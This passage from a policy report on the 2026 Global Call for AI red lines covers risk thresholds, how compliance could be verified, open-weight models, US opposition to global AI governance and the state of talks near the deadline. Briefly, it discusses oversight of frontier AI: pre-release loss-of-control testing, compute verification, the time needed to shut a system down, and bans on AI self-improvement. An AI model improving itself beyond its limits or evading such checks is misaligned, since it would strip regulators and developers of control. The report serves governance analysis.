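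Critics replied that this left little for anyone to sign. A red line suggests a recognisable point at which governments take drastic action, but the Call's examples mostly describe bad things that AI might do. Some of those things are already happening. Governments use AI for surveillance, and models give some help with weapons. Signatories may also have had different lines in mind, which could cause conflict when somebody writes one down.

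Segerie answers that a threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. He points out that regulators in aviation and nuclear power work with limits such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. They could have chosen a number ten times higher or lower, but with a number, companies know when to stop. A technical body could set such limits for AI and revise them as the science improves.

Jackson and colleagues describe a difficulty with this comparison. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the probability of each, but nobody can make a complete list for a general-purpose AI system because it operates in open-ended settings. Two honest experts could give yearly risk estimates for the same model that differ a hundredfold, as forecasters' estimates already do. Limits on quantities people can count, such as the days between training and use or the hours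 needed to shut a system down, avoid this problem but are less directly tied to the harm.

The critics are right about the Call's text, but the chemical treaty shows that negotiators can make a broad ban workable. The campaigners left the hardest part of the task to diplomats and gave them about 15 months to do it.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Some outside checks already exist. METR and Apollo Research test models before release, and METR has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of loss of control. But developers give these testers access voluntarily, and Schwab and colleagues cite complaints from evaluators that access is inconsistent and that they get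 days instead of weeks to run their tests.

Researchers are also working on chips and cryptographic methods that could confirm how much computing power went into a training run without exposing the model. These could be used to check compliance with a limit on the size of training runs, but they would not reveal what an agent did inside a company's research software. Checking compliance with a ban on self-improvement would therefore still depend on people with access to the company.

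Reports from employees are the easiest way to detect breaches, because employees see them first. The governments in Paris promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. Such channels would have limited value in a country where reporting a secret military programme is a crime. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for almost two decades, although tens of thousands of people worked on it.

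Verification could deter some breaches without being perfect. If inspectors had a 30% chance of detecting a breach each year, a company or government that kept breaching a line would have about an 83% chance of being caught within five years. That could be enough to deter a slow project, such as a chain of ever larger training runs. It would not be enough for a single release of dangerous model weights, because the harm might be permanent by the time anybody noticed.

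### Published models and people who ignore the rules

A red line can prevent the release of new open-weight models, but it cannot recall those already published. It is most useful if no published model has the dangerous capability yet. Capable models for hacking and virology are already available, so a ban on publishing stronger ones would limit how bad the problem became. Defenders could use the time gained to fix software or stockpile vaccines. The ban would also take away tools that honest people rely on. Hugging Face, for example, relied on an open-weight model when commercial models refused to help it investigate the break-in.

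Terrorists and criminals will not obey a treaty, but most of the proposed red lines bind the companies that supply the tools they would use. The Chemical Weapons Convention works similarly. Its members must make the forbidden acts crimes at home and control trade in the listed chemicals. An attack is still possible, but the attacker has to deceive a supplier or find one willing to break the law.

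A single developer in a country that has not signed could undermine a red line on weapons assistance or hacking by publishing a model for everybody. The United States and China would therefore have to sign any such agreement, because companies there build almost all of the most capable models.

### The American position

The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," said Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House's science and technology office, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that governance must be local because countries have different needs. At the UN Security Council, he called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

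Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said the United States would reject any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not stifle AI, which he called bigger than the industrial revolution. He promised to watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) describes Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman heading to the UN to ask for oversight as the president dismissed it. The next day they briefed the Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre.

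The US refusal leaves room for some cooperation. In June, a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw potential benefits in working with other countries on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Days after his UN speech, Trump agreed to a dialogue with China. A direct agreement between the two countries would need no new institution, and their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is a precedent. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes building on that statement with official talks about military uses of AI. A limit on AI self-improvement would be far harder to agree on, because both countries may want AI that can improve itself.

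Other countries could act without the US government by closing their markets to models that cross a line. Researchers disagree about how much this would achieve. Among the studies that Schwab and colleagues review, one argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just supply more paperwork in Europe. Another replies that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive. The second argument would fit a ban on a capability, since paperwork cannot change what a model can do. But closing a market would not stop a company from building the model and using it privately in its own country.

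A disaster might change American policy. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. The Hugging Face break-in, a small test of this idea, led to speeches, two declarations and a dialogue, but no prohibition. Waiting for something worse is a poor plan because the worst outcomes could not be undone.

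### The deadline at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, less than a month before the Global Call's deadline, no group of governments had agreed on a specific new prohibition aimed at these catastrophes. The EU's existing bans are binding, but they are meant to protect people's rights rather than to prevent these catastrophes. The September call and the Paris Declaration concern testing, shutdown and the sharing of information. The talks on autonomous weapons ended in November without a mandate to negotiate a ban.

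On 24 November the UN secretary-general asked countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). That period could end almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and safeguards need not include prohibitions.

On 8 December, China said that it supported a global framework for AI safety (Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026)). It had already proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argued for a system centred on the United Nations in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference. China supports a UN system and the United States refuses one, so the two countries disagree about who should make the rules and have not yet discussed what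 to forbid.

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have a public body that can evaluate AI models, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds. The other ten governments could give their evaluators that power now through domestic law.
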